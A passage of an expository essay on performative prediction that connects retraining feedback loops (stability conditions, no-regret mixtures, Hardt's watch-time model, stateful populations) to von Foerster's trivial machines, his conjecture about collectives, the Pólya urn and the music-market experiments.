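Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting a platform draw a model at random each time from a fixed collection, or mixture, instead of requiring it to use a single model. The mixture is performatively stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the data the mixture produces.

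Suppose the traffic service tosses a coin each morning and publishes either 0.50 or 0.51. After 0.50 the bridge jams, and after 0.51 it stays clear. Over time, half the logged outcomes are 1 and half are 0, so the best single forecast for that log is 1/2, with a loss of 0.25. The mixture's loss is about 0.255, so retraining could reduce it by only about 0.005. Moving the two forecasts closer together makes the possible gain arbitrarily small.

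Farina and Perdomo's theorem shows how to find such a mixture using any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss per round ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model chosen with hindsight. If the algorithm runs for T rounds, the mixture that draws from its T models with equal chances is stable up to the average regret per round, for any distribution map. The proof relies on the fact that no-regret guarantees hold even against an adversary who sees each model before choosing the data, so they also hold when the data come from a public that reacts to the model.

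One such algorithm is retraining on the entire log instead of the latest data. In the failure case, the forecast is then the average of all past outcomes:

| Round | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0 |

The outcomes keep alternating, but the forecasts approach 1/2. A mixture of the first 100 forecasts has an average loss of 0.275, and a mixture of the first 1,000 has 0.253, compared with 0.25 for the best fixed forecast. The method also helps the service that forecasts delays in minutes. If the service first forecasts 20 and then publishes the average of all the delays so far, its next forecasts are 0, 10, 8.3, 8.1 and 8.06. These approach the correct forecast of 8, which the service could not reach by copying yesterday's delay.

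The mixture is stable in the sense that the company has no reason to change its model, but the bridge still jams on half the days. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that in the worst cases a stable solution has the highest performative risk of all.

The approach also extends to several forecasters. When several navigation apps affect the same roads, an earlier guarantee required the squares of their ρ values to add up to less than 1. Six apps with a ρ of 0.4 each would meet this condition, with a sum of 0.96, but a seventh would raise the sum to 1.12 and the guarantee would no longer hold for any of them. The condition is unnecessary if each app uses a no-regret algorithm.

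The number of models can be a practical obstacle, since a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number of releases to roughly d·log(1/e), where d is the number of parameters and e is the acceptable error. They also show that if ρ is at most 1, the company can average the parameters of all the models in such a mixture to get a single stable model. This includes the borderline case of ρ = 1, where ordinary retraining may never settle.

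### Watch time and the series 1, 3, 7, 15

These results treat a model's influence as something to keep small or to hedge against. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, allows it to be large but assumes that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. His opening example is the prediction of watch time. Let f* be the stable signal, for instance the quality of a video, and let f(t) be the watch time that the model predicts in round t. The average time people really spend on the video is

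αf* + βf(t)

where α is the strength of the signal and β the strength of the feedback. A positive β means that promotion makes people watch for longer. For traffic, β would be negative.

The platform now fits a new model by squared loss. It may also add a penalty δ on large predictions, which machine learners call regularisation and normally use to keep a model from fitting noise. For each video, the platform chooses the number a that minimises

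(a − αf* − βf(t))² + δa²

Setting the slope to zero gives (1 + δ)a = αf* + βf(t), so the next model is

f(t+1) = (αf* + βf(t)) / (1 + δ)

This result doesn't depend on how often each video appears in the log, as long as every video appears sometimes. The update leaves the value αf*/(1 + δ − β) unchanged, and each round multiplies the distance from that value by β/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges exactly when |β| < 1 + δ.

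For a video with a quality of one minute (f* = 1), and with α = 1, β = 2 and δ = 0, each new prediction is one plus twice the last. If the first prediction is 0, the next four are 1, 3, 7 and 15, which are the partial sums of Kauffman's series 1 + a + aa + … for a = 2. The fixed point is −1, as it was for that series. A model that predicted −1 minutes would be performatively stable, because by the formula people would watch for 1 − 2 = −1 minutes. But watch time can't be negative, and retraining moves any other prediction further from −1.

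With δ = 2 the picture changes:

| Penalty | Predictions, in minutes | Recorded watch times | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 | 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 | 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 | Both grow without limit |
| δ = 2 | 0, 0.33, 0.56, 0.70, 0.80 | 1, 1.67, 2.11, 2.41, 2.60 | Predictions approach 1, watch times approach 3 |

In real life, the growth in the first row would stop because videos end. If every video is ten minutes long, all the predictions eventually reach ten minutes. They would then be perfectly accurate but useless for telling a good video from a poor one. Retraining on the whole log would only delay this. The predictions would rise by a minute a round up to five minutes, then more and more slowly towards ten.

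In the second row, the model predicts one minute for a video that people watch for three, and retraining never corrects this. The penalised process has settled on a value that is not stable for the original squared loss. Anagnostides and colleagues' warning that extra regularisation can eliminate the meaningful equilibria applies here. Hardt answers that the ranking would still be right even though the minutes are wrong, because a video of half the quality would settle at half the prediction. Hardt's second remedy rescales the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. It recovers the direction of the signal for any positive β, from almost any start. If a click depends 90% on the ranking and 10% on quality, retraining still settles on quality eventually, though each round removes only about a tenth of the error.

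Whether this remedy is good enough depends on what the predictions are for. A platform that only needs a ranking can tolerate errors in the predicted minutes, but drivers can't. In the bridge example, where β is −1.5, a penalty of δ = 1 would make the forecasts converge to 5.7 minutes, but the actual delay would be 11.4 minutes.

The videos stay in order of quality only under certain assumptions. In Hardt's main case, every video has the same β. Suppose instead that β varies and δ is 2. A video of quality 1 that responds strongly to promotion, with β = 2.5, ends up with a prediction of 2. It ranks above a better video, with quality 1.2 and β = 2, whose prediction is 1.2. Hardt acknowledges that the result in such cases need not be in proportion to quality.

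The assumption that feedback is proportional to the prediction matters even more. Under Hardt's rule, video A's accidental three-second lead over the equally good B would shrink every round, as long as β is below 1 + δ. In the opening example, the lead lasted forever because the top position added five seconds however narrow the lead was. Real lists have positions, so a fixed bonus probably describes a single page better. Averaged over many visitors with different lists, the effect may be closer to Hardt's rule.

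### Two theories of fixed points

An eigenform satisfies O(A) = A. A performatively stable model satisfies G(θ) = θ, where G is one round of deploying a model, recording what people do and fitting the next model. The two equations have the same form, and the sequence 1, 3, 7, 15 arises in both theories. The vocabulary of both is slightly misleading, because neither an eigenform nor a performatively stable model has to return to its place after a push, as the everyday meaning of "stable" implies.

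Performative prediction mainly adds what the theory of eigenforms lacked: conditions under which a fixed point exists, an example in which none does, a rate at which retraining approaches the fixed point, and a threshold beyond which retraining may not converge. It replaces von Foerster's hedge, "should there exist values", with assumptions that an engineer can check. Kauffman has called it "enlightening and frustrating" that every recursion has a fixed point at the abstract level. His frustration is reasonable, because in performative prediction a fixed point may not exist, and retraining may not reach one that does.

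Both theories deal with a missing fixed point by enlarging the set of possible solutions. For the operation −1/x, Kauffman adds the imaginary number i to the domain. For the bridge, Farina and Perdomo add mixtures of models. A company can deploy a mixture by tossing a coin, and there are algorithms that lead to one, but nothing comparable leads to i.

Navigation apps that share the roads also resemble von Foerster's two observers, each of whose settled behaviour produces the other's, because each app's data depend on the forecasts of all the others. Von Foerster again described the equilibrium, and the later theory provides a way to reach a version of it.

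The hardness result also has a consequence for the theory of eigenforms. If finding fixed points is intractable in general, then observers who quickly settle on stable objects must sense and move in ways that belong to some easier class of operations, such as those that bring different starting points closer together. That would be a substantive claim about observers, but neither von Foerster nor Kauffman makes it.

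### What the equations take as given

The distribution map specifies what data a model will produce, but not how. In the basic framework, the map also doesn't depend on earlier deployments, so a model has the same effect whenever the platform deploys it. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on a credit-scoring simulator that combined real borrowers' records with an invented response, in which applicants shift their features in proportion to the model's weights. This was a sensible way to check the mathematics, but it doesn't show how real applicants behave. On the video platform, the map would combine the effect of a video's position with any change in visitors' tastes. Kauffman's operation O had the same defect. Hardt's α and β do separate the model's influence from the rest, but only under his assumption about how people respond.

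The framework also assumes that someone has already chosen which variables to record. If the log includes watch time but not whether visitors later regretted watching, no loss calculated from it can depend on regret, and a stable model may be stable only with respect to the recorded variables.

The choice of loss has the most serious consequences. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two hospital models. The first estimates patients' risk of death. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies and the estimate looks correct. The second estimates the risk that a discharged patient will have to return. A high estimate prompts follow-up care, the patient stays well, and the estimate looks wrong. A loss based on prediction error therefore scores the first model better than the second. The paper describes two attitudes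 to such effects, taken from the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. One welcomes performativity where it does good, at the risk of letting people's values damage a model's credibility. The other tries to counteract it, and may give up benefits like those of the second model.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to this approach because it treats performativity as a technical problem and looks for an equilibrium instead of keeping institutions continuously engaged. The objection is fair about the loss, which every theorem here takes as given, but it undervalues the theorems, which a company can use to work out when routine retraining will go wrong and what to do about it. A hospital that retrained the first model on its own records could find it stable even if the patients' deaths were preventable, because no error in the data would prompt the hospital to check.

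## Learning about people who change while they are predicted

The basic distribution map doesn't account for people's memory. Someone who has just watched nine cooking videos may skip a tenth that they would have watched earlier, even though neither the video nor the model has changed. This dependence on history was central to von Foerster's account of living things, and he concluded that an observer can't work out such a system's rules just by watching what it does.

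### Trivial and non-trivial machines

Von Foerster used "machine" to mean any well-defined rule that turns inputs into outputs, regardless of what carries it out. He described two kinds, both deterministic. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. A non-trivial machine has an internal state that affects its output and changes with its history.

Suppose a visitor to the video platform likes variety. The visitor has two inputs (a cooking or a football video), two outputs (watching or skipping) and two internal states, which we could call moods.

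| Mood before | Video | Response | Mood after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cooking | Cooking | Watches | Wants football |
| Wants cooking | Football | Skips | Wants cooking |
| Wants football | Cooking | Skips | Wants football |
| Wants football | Football | Watches | Wants cooking |

If the visitor starts out wanting cooking videos and gets three in a row, they watch the first and skip the other two. If the second video is about football instead, they watch all three. How this visitor responds to a cooking video depends on what came before it.

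Whether a machine is trivial depends partly on what the observer counts as the input. This visitor's mood depends only on the previous video, so if a model takes the last two videos as its input, each pair has a fixed response. But if another visitor's mood flipped after every cooking video and stayed the same after football, the model would need the whole history, because missing one cooking video would reverse every later prediction.

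### Counting the possibilities

Von Foerster supported his pessimism by counting possible machines. With n input symbols and n output symbols, there are n^n trivial machines, since each input can lead to any of the n outputs. A machine with z internal states needs a separate list of outputs for each state, which gives n^(nz) possibilities. His formula leaves out the rule that determines the next state, and including it multiplies the number by z^(nz).

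| Symbols (n) | States (z) | Possible output rules | Possible output and next-state rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 256 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.3 billion | About 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 4 | 24 | About 6.3 × 10^57 | About 2 × 10^190 |
| 4 | 256 | More than 10^616 | More than 10^3082 |

An observer testing one candidate every microsecond since the universe began would have tested fewer than 10^24. Von Foerster therefore called the problem "transcomputational". He also told a story about W. Ross Ashby, a British cybernetician at his laboratory, who built a small machine with four inputs, four outputs and four internal states. Ashby asked graduate students to work out its rules by the next morning, and they were still trying at six. He consoled them by saying that there were 10^126 possibilities. Neither column of the table supports that figure.

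A machine with many possible versions can still be easy to identify, because one observation can rule out many of them at once. Von Foerster's example of a trivial machine, which scrambles four letters, has 24 possible versions, and four trials are enough to identify the right one. The variety-loving visitor is almost as easy to identify. Suppose the platform knows that the visitor follows fixed rules and has at most two moods. It shows three cooking videos, and the visitor watches the first and skips the other two. The first two responses differ, so the first video must have changed the mood. The third response is the same as the second, so skipping a cooking video does not change the mood. The platform then shows football, cooking, football, football and cooking, and the visitor skips only the last football video. After these eight responses, only one of the 256 possible machines fits.

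Real difficulty comes from states that rarely show themselves. Suppose there are four kinds of video, and a visitor behaves unusually only after one particular run of ten. There are 4^10 such runs, just over a million, and the platform might have to try nearly all of them. The eight videos were also enough only because the platform knew the number of moods. Without a limit on the number of states, any finite record fits a machine that will do something different next time. So von Foerster's conclusion is right in the general case, although his count doesn't establish it. (One of his propositions, as printed, calls non-trivial machines "analytically determinable", but this contradicts his whole argument and is presumably a misprint.)

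He thought such machines were sometimes predictable. If you keep taking the square root of a positive number, the results predictably approach 1. But repeated fourth roots also approach 1, so the result doesn't show which operation was used. Likewise, if the platform alternates cooking and football videos, the visitor soon watches every video, and the log looks the same as that of a visitor who watches anything.

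### Trivialisation

Von Foerster used the word "trivialisation" for turning a non-trivial machine into a trivial one. He didn't object to this in cars and toasters, and he described farming as a successful trivialisation of nature, since someone who tills today can count on bread later. But he objected to people doing it to each other. A pupil asked when Napoleon was born passes the test by answering "1769" but fails by answering "seven years before the Declaration of Independence", even though both answers are right. He argued that a perfect score shows only that the pupil has become completely predictable.

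Schools make pupils predictable by changing them, but a platform can get similar predictability just by narrowing what people can do. If it shows the variety-loving visitor only cooking videos, they watch one at most and skip the rest. A model that always predicts a skip is then almost perfectly accurate, even though the visitor's rules have not changed, and the log no longer shows the mood in which the visitor would have watched. High accuracy can therefore mean that the platform knows its visitors well or that it has left them little choice. The staff could find out which by restoring some choice, for instance by mixing in other subjects, and checking whether the predictions still hold.

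Performative prediction creates a mild version of the same temptation. In the earlier example of finishing rates, the performatively optimal model lowered its loss by making visitors more one-sided. Predictability is not harmful in itself. For example, everyone benefits when drivers reliably stop at red lights. Von Foerster's complaint applies when someone removes options that the people affected would have wanted.

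### Populations that remember

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, added history to the mathematical theory. They replaced the distribution map with a transition map, Tr, which gives the new data distribution from the old one and the deployed model:

d(t) = Tr(d(t−1); θ(t))

In one example, the response to the new model replaces a fixed share of the old distribution in each round, so the influence of earlier models fades gradually. In another, news travels at different speeds, so one group responds to the current model, another to the previous one, and a third to the one before that.

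This has the form of a non-trivial machine, with the model as its input and the population's distribution as its internal state. But the institution sees that distribution in every round, whereas von Foerster's observer sees only outputs. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that, with this access, specialised algorithms can be more efficient than reinforcement learning, the general method of learning by trial and reward. It is optimistic to assume that a video platform has such access, because its logs record what people watched but not what they have grown tired of.

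Sensitivity, ε, now limits the effects of both the earlier data and the model. If two rounds start from different data and use different models, the resulting data differ by at most ε times the sum of those two differences. The main theorem extends the condition ρ < 1 from the theory without memory to ρ + ε < 1. Under this condition, retraining converges to a stable pair: a distribution that the model leaves unchanged and a model that best fits that distribution.

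Brown and colleagues show with a simple case that the stricter condition is necessary. In their case, put in terms of watch time, people watch for one minute, plus ε times the previous round's watch time, plus ε times the predicted watch time. Under squared loss, ρ equals ε, so the condition requires ε to be below 1/2. If ε is 0.6 and the previous round's watch time has no effect, retraining settles at 2.5 minutes. When the previous round does have an effect, each new prediction is one plus 1.2 times the last, so a first prediction of 1 leads to 2.2, 3.6, 5.4 and so on without limit.

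Memory can also make short experiments misleading. If the platform in this example keeps one model in place, watch time eventually settles at 2.5 minutes plus 1.5 times the prediction. Raising the prediction by a minute therefore adds 36 seconds in the first round but 90 seconds in the long run. A one-round test would miss more than half of the effect.

One response is to wait for people to catch up before retraining. Brown and colleagues tried this in a simulation based on the credit records of 18,357 people, copied into three groups that reacted to new models one round apart. When the model's influence was weak or moderate, waiting three rounds reduced the number of retrainings needed, but it always took more rounds overall. Waiting did little to improve fairness. At moderate influence, the quickest group received about 2% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten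 rounds, whichever schedule the lender used.

These results require ε below 1, which means that two populations with different pasts become alike if they live under the same model for long enough. That rules out lasting changes, such as when a visitor learns to cook from the videos and no longer needs them. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify in practice that a fixed transition map exists, let alone to measure its sensitivity.

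Audiences also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the platform. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) treats each round's data as a mixture in which one share comes from an outside source and the rest responds to the model. The outside share weakens the feedback, so the condition for retraining becomes (1 − w)ρ < 1, where w is the smallest outside share in any round. If at least half of the data always come from outside, any ρ below 2 meets this condition. However, the stable model now moves whenever the outside source changes. Retraining follows the stable model with a delay, and its guarantee weakens as the stable model's total movement grows. Retraining therefore works under mild drift but not when the shifts are large and unpredictable.

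Farina and Perdomo drop the restrictions on memory, letting each round's data depend in any way on every model deployed so far. They prove that a no-regret algorithm still produces what they call a performatively stable sequence, which in the long run passes the same test as a stable mixture. The platform doesn't need to know anything about how people change. This is a precise version of von Foerster's point that one can predict a system without identifying it, and it has the same limitation. If the variety-loving visitor sees only cooking, a model that always predicts a skip passes the test. The test compares models only on the data people actually produced, so it can't show that the visitor would have watched everything on an alternating list.

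### What three successive models reveal

Hardt challenges von Foerster's pessimism more directly by showing how to measure the strength of feedback from retraining alone. Under Hardt's update rule, with no penalty on large predictions, each new prediction equals the stable signal plus β times the previous prediction. If three successive models predict 10, 9 and 8.5 minutes for a video, the second change is half the first, so β is 0.5.

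1. The prediction changes by −1 and then by −0.5. Dividing the second change by the first gives β = 0.5, so each predicted minute adds 30 seconds of watching.
2. The stable signal is 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4 minutes, which is how long people would watch without the model's influence.
3. Retraining would eventually settle at 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8 minutes, so the platform can deploy that prediction immediately.

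The calculation works even if retraining does not converge. The runaway predictions 1, 3 and 7 from the earlier example give β = (7 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 2 and a stable signal of 3 − 2 × 1 = 1 minute, both of which are correct. If the strength of feedback varies between videos, the platform can do the calculation separately for each one.

It is striking that the platform can learn how strongly it influences people without running an experiment, but this doesn't refute von Foerster. In Hardt's basic model, the average response to a given prediction never depends on what came before, so the audience is a trivial machine, which von Foerster agreed an observer can identify. Here a prediction of 10 leads to 9, and a prediction of 9 leads to 8.5. These two points are enough to determine the response if one already knows that it is a straight line and that it stays the same.

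When the signal or the feedback varies over time, the same three numbers have many explanations, as Hardt acknowledges. Here are three that fit exactly:

| What might be happening | First retraining | Second retraining | Latest watch time without the model's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal and feedback are constant | 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 | 4 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5 | 4 minutes |
| There is no feedback, and interest is falling | 9 + 0 × 10 = 9 | 8.5 + 0 × 9 = 8.5 | 8.5 minutes |
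| The signal is constant, and feedback is growing | 1 + 0.80 × 10 = 9 | 1 + 0.83 × 9 = 8.5 | 1 minute |

The platform may have caused none of the watching or most of it. More retraining would not show how much, because the signal and the feedback could both change again in every round.

Memory can make the method's estimate wrong even when all the rules are constant. If the audience that remembers its previous watch time instead has ε = 0.4, retraining converges, and the successive predictions starting from 1 are 1, 1.8 and 2.44. Hardt's calculation gives β = 0.8, but a predicted minute adds only 0.4 minutes in the round when people respond to it, and the other 0.4 comes from memory. Later predictions follow the same pattern, so the sequence doesn't reveal the mistake. The platform could detect it by deploying the same model twice in a row. After the prediction of 1.8, people watch for 2.44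 minutes. If the platform repeats that prediction, an audience without memory would watch for 2.44 minutes again, but this one watches for about 2.7.

### Learning from a sample that reacts

In the examples so far, the platform could observe everyone it affects. In practice, a company often tests a model on a small group first. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask how well such a model will do on the whole population when the sample, the population or both respond to its predictions. One of their examples is a navigation app that tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area.

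They prove upper limits on how much worse the model can do outside the sample. In ordinary learning theory, such limits shrink towards zero as the sample grows. Here they do so only if the share of the sample that reacts also shrinks towards zero. If a fixed share keeps reacting, more data doesn't remove the uncertainty. The limit may also grow exponentially with the number of retraining rounds. Whether it does depends on essentially the same quantity, ρ + ε, that decides whether retraining converges for a population with memory.

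Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing a population and learning from it. In the worst case, people in the sample act as predicted while the rest of the population does the opposite. For example, drivers in San Francisco trust the app and behave as it forecast, so the model looks excellent in testing, but it fails on release because drivers elsewhere do the opposite.

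The paper illustrates the limits with German employment records. A job centre might use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and the training might then change the outcome by helping people find work. Among 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, at least one recorded characteristic changed within 14 days for 1,816, or about 3%. With 95% confidence, the resulting limit on the extra loss is about 0.3, of which only 0.01 comes from ordinary sampling error. The loss is logarithmic, so a model that gave everyone a 50% chance would score 0.69. A reaction by 3% of the sample is therefore enough to make the guarantee very weak.

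Rodemann and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a finding about job centres. The records don't include any predictions, so nobody can tell how many of the 1,816 changes a model would have caused. In a second exercise, they simulated training between 1% and 50% of a group of 41,585 people and assumed that everyone trained found a job. The limit rose with the number of people trained. This shows how the formula behaves, but it isn't evidence that real training programmes make people harder to predict.

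The trade-off also applies only to worst-case guarantees for someone who knows very little about how people react. Hardt's calculation works only if the predictions change from one round to the next, since otherwise it divides by zero. Changing people makes it harder to learn what they would have done anyway, but it is also how one learns about their reactions. Rodemann and colleagues similarly conclude in their practical advice that the model fitted before anyone reacted has the tightest guarantee, and that later samples are useful for estimating how many people in the population will respond.

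### The part of the claim that survives

Von Foerster was right that an observer can't identify the rules behind behaviour from the behaviour alone, but he underestimated what an observer can learn with some prior knowledge. An observer can identify a user's rules only by assuming something about how the user changes. Eight videos were enough for a visitor assumed to have at most two moods, and three models were enough for an audience assumed to have a fixed linear response. An observer can use a log to disprove such assumptions but not to prove them.

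A platform can run an experiment to test whether an earlier model still affects how people behave. It could give one group of visitors an old model, then a new one, then the old one again, while a comparable group keeps the old model throughout. In the last round, both groups have the same model and face the same outside conditions. If they still behave differently, the new model has had a lasting effect on the people who used it, and a rule that considers only the current model can't describe their behavior.

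## Predictable from outside, beyond control from inside

At a 1976 seminar he led in Cuernavaca, Mexico, the social critic Ivan Illich described "counterproductivity", in which a system disorganises itself until it becomes foreign to the people who make it up. Von Foerster, who was taking part, replied with a guess about why people might come to see a collective that consists only of themselves as foreign. Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher and engineer, reported the reply and called it "von Foerster's conjecture".

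### The conjecture and its proof

*The unlikely encounter between von Foerster and Snowden* (Chavalarias, 2016) quotes Dupuy's report of a conjecture by von Foerster, which extends the idea of the trivial machine from individuals to the bonds between them. The more "trivial" or "rigid" these bonds are, the less an observer learns from one person's behaviour if they already know how everyone else behaves. Von Foerster's example of a trivial bond was imitation. He conjectured that as the bonds become more trivial, the collective will seem to its members to have dynamics of its own that escape their control, and an outside observer will find it easier to model.

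He added that the behaviour of the whole still consists only of people's reactions to predictions of that behaviour. In Merton's bank run, for example, each depositor withdraws money because the others seem about to. An economist who knows this can predict the run, but no single depositor can stop it by staying calm.

The conjecture may not be von Foerster's. In *Estrangement of Meaning in a Wealth of Information*, the sociologist Fabian Muniesa (2025) points out that it appears nowhere in von Foerster's published work and concludes that the idea is entirely Dupuy's. That conclusion goes a little too far, since von Foerster could have stated the conjecture without publishing it, but without a published source, nobody can check Dupuy's wording against a text by von Foerster.

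Moshe Koppel, Henri Atlan and Dupuy proved a formal version of the conjecture in *Von-Foerster's Conjecture* (1987). They applied information theory, which measures uncertainty, to probabilistic automata, machines that have internal states and behave partly by chance. Because the theorem is about automata, it can't establish that people feel powerless, and anyone who applies it to a platform has to show that the platform's visitors meet its definitions.

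A simple example shows what von Foerster's notion of triviality measures. Suppose 1,000 visitors to the video platform each choose between videos A and B. If they all toss fair coins, someone who knows 999 of the choices still has one bit of uncertainty about the last, where a bit is the uncertainty in one fair coin toss. If one visitor tosses a coin and everyone else copies the result, no uncertainty remains. Recording all the choices takes 1,000 bits in the first case and one bit in the second.

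Yet before anyone has chosen, the copiers' vote is harder to predict than the coin-tossers'. The coin-tossers will almost certainly give A between 450 and 550 votes, while the copiers will give it either 1,000 or none. The copiers' result becomes predictable only after the first choice. They haven't lost control of it as a group, either, because the first of them to choose decided it, probably without knowing.

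### The Pólya urn

Dupuy's favourite illustration was the Pólya urn. It starts with one blue and one white ball. Someone draws a ball without looking, returns it to the urn along with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

After one draw the urn holds either two blue balls and one white or the reverse. The chance that the first two draws are both blue is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the chance that both are white is the same. The chance of drawing one of each is the remaining 1/3.

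| Draws so far | Balls in the urn | Possible numbers of blue balls | Chance of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 or 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 5 | 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 1/4 |

The pattern holds for any number of draws *n*. Any particular order of *k* blue and *n* − *k* white draws has a chance of *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives the chance of drawing blue *k* times, which is 1/(*n* + 1) whatever *k* is. In the long run, the share of blue balls is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0% to 100%.

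In any one run, however, the share of blue balls settles down. When the urn holds 1,000 balls, another draw can move the share by at most a tenth of a percentage point. On average it doesn't move, because the chance of drawing blue equals the current share. Nothing pulls the share towards a particular value, so it stays near wherever the early draws left it.

Chavalarias retells this with two social networks in the French version of the article, *Rencontre improbable entre von Foerster et Snowden* (Chavalarias, 2015). The networks are identical and open on the same day with one user each. From time to time, a random user of either network invites a newcomer, who always accepts. In a simulation of 1,000 sign-ups, one network's share settled at around 80%. Analysts would be tempted to conclude that it was the better product. In an earlier essay, *La société (re)commandée* (Chavalarias, 2012),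 Chavalarias imagined a creature that lives inside the urn and takes 80% to be the goal of the process.

An observer who knows the rule can forecast the majority colour early in a run. Before the first draw, each colour has a 50% chance of ending up with the majority. After one blue draw, blue's chance is 75%. If eight of the first ten draws are blue, it is about 97%. The observer can also exploit the rule by slipping an extra blue ball into the urn. Doing this at the start raises blue's chance to 75%, but doing it after 1,000 draws changes almost nothing. Chavalarias worries about this kind of manipulation, and notes that 10,000 extra "likes" or followers cost a few dozen dollars.

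He attributes the insiders' mistake to their being inside, but the analysts in his example make the same mistake and need not be users of either network. Knowing the rule or seeing the process run more than once protects people from this mistake, and a user could learn the rule without leaving the network.

### Do recommenders make relations more trivial?

Chavalarias calls the invitation rule the most trivial recommender possible, because each newcomer does exactly what one acquaintance did. He argues that recommenders and rankings push real relations in the same direction. They suggest actions based on what other people have done, and they reduce opinions to ratings and likes, which are easy to copy. He reports that 70% of internet users trust recommendations from strangers, 90% trust those from people they know, and 60% of Netflix purchases follow a recommendation.

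These figures show that recommendations are influential, but not that one person's choices have become a better guide to another's, which is what von Foerster meant by a trivial bond. A personalised list could even make them a worse guide by sending similar visitors to different videos. Chavalarias acknowledges that empirical studies disagree about whether recommenders concentrate consumption on a few hits or spread it out, and that models based on the urn allow both, depending on how a company sets its algorithm. This weakens the general argument a great deal, because triviality then results from a company's settings and not from recommendation as such.

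One of his remedies is to base recommendations on people whom users know offline, which would make fake accounts less useful. But according to his own figures, users trust these people most, so the remedy might make the bonds more rigid.

### The music market

Chavalarias's main evidence comes from an experiment that could run the same music market more than once. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants rated each song they played and could then download it.

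Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into "worlds" of about 700 people. Each world started with no downloads, and its members saw only their own world's counts. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with eight worlds each time. In the first experiment, every participant saw the songs in a random arrangement. In the second, the site listed them from most to least downloaded.

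The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who saw no counts, and unpredictability by how much a song's share differed, on average, between two worlds. Visible counts increased both inequality and unpredictability, and both increased further when the site sorted the list. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts wrote in The New York Times that the song "Lockdown" ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the top five in quality had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five.

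This agrees with the conjecture in one respect. The participants in each world produced a clear chart that could easily be mistaken for a judgment of the songs, but similar people in another world produced a different chart.

### Picking the winner early

For the outsider's view, Chavalarias relies on a reanalysis of the same downloads. In *Predictability in an 'Unpredictable' Artificial Cultural Market*, Ormerod and Glass (2009) asked how soon someone could identify the song that would finish first. When a few songs pull ahead, they raise the mean number of downloads per song but barely change the median. Ormerod and Glass therefore waited until the mean exceeded the median by more than 10% for two downloads in a row, then checked which song was leading.

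| What participants saw | Worlds | Average share of the winning song | Worlds where the sole early leader won |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counts | 2 | 4% | 0 |
| Counts, songs in random order | 8 | 8% | 0 |
| Counts, most popular songs first | 8 | 15% | 4 |

In the four successful cases, the signal came after roughly 40 to 60 of about 1,000 downloads, when the leading song had 7 to 13 downloads. A random guess among 48 songs would be right about 2% of the time. If the two kinds of world with visible counts were equally easy to predict, the chance of all four successes falling in the sorted worlds would be only about 4%.

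Sorting probably made the winner easier to spot early, but the evidence is limited. Ormerod and Glass write that in the sorted worlds one can always identify the winner very early, either alone or within a small group. Their results contradict this, because in one of those worlds the eventual winner was among 11 songs tied for third place. They also tested the rule on two data sets they had not used to develop it, and it picked the winner in one and the runner-up in the other.

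### Who was inside and who was outside

Chavalarias concludes that the two studies together confirm the conjecture, one from the inside and the other from the outside, but neither study compared the two points of view. He grants that Salganik and colleagues had probably never heard of the conjecture. That alone wouldn't matter, since a study can support a theory its authors don't know.

Salganik and colleagues found the market unpredictable by comparing worlds, which only an outsider could do because each participant saw just one. But Ormerod and Glass's rule uses only the current download counts, which everyone in the sorted worlds had on the screen. Any participant with a calculator could have checked whether the mean was 10% above the median, and the leading song was at the top of the list, although Chavalarias describes the outsider as an omniscient agent with the complete history.

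In both studies, predictability depended on timing. Social influence made the winner harder to predict from the songs themselves before downloads began, but easier to predict from the download counts soon afterwards. The urn and the 1,000 copiers behave the same way.

Nobody asked the participants whether the chart seemed to escape their control, so the conjecture's claim about how a collective looks to its members remains untested. That claim is also what distinguishes the conjecture from simpler theories. Salganik and Watts (2009) explain in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that models of cumulative advantage, in which popular things become more popular, already predicted the extreme inequality and the dependence on early accidents. Some of these models are decades older than the conjecture, and they don't mention observers.

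The conjecture also requires an observer outside the collective, and a platform does not have one. The researchers were nearly outsiders because they did not share their forecasts with the participants. A video platform, however, uses its forecasts to arrange the page. Muniesa similarly describes users who like and unlike things while the company that observes them also "controls the engine". Chavalarias, too, accepts that attempts to view a society from outside change it.

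### Later experiments

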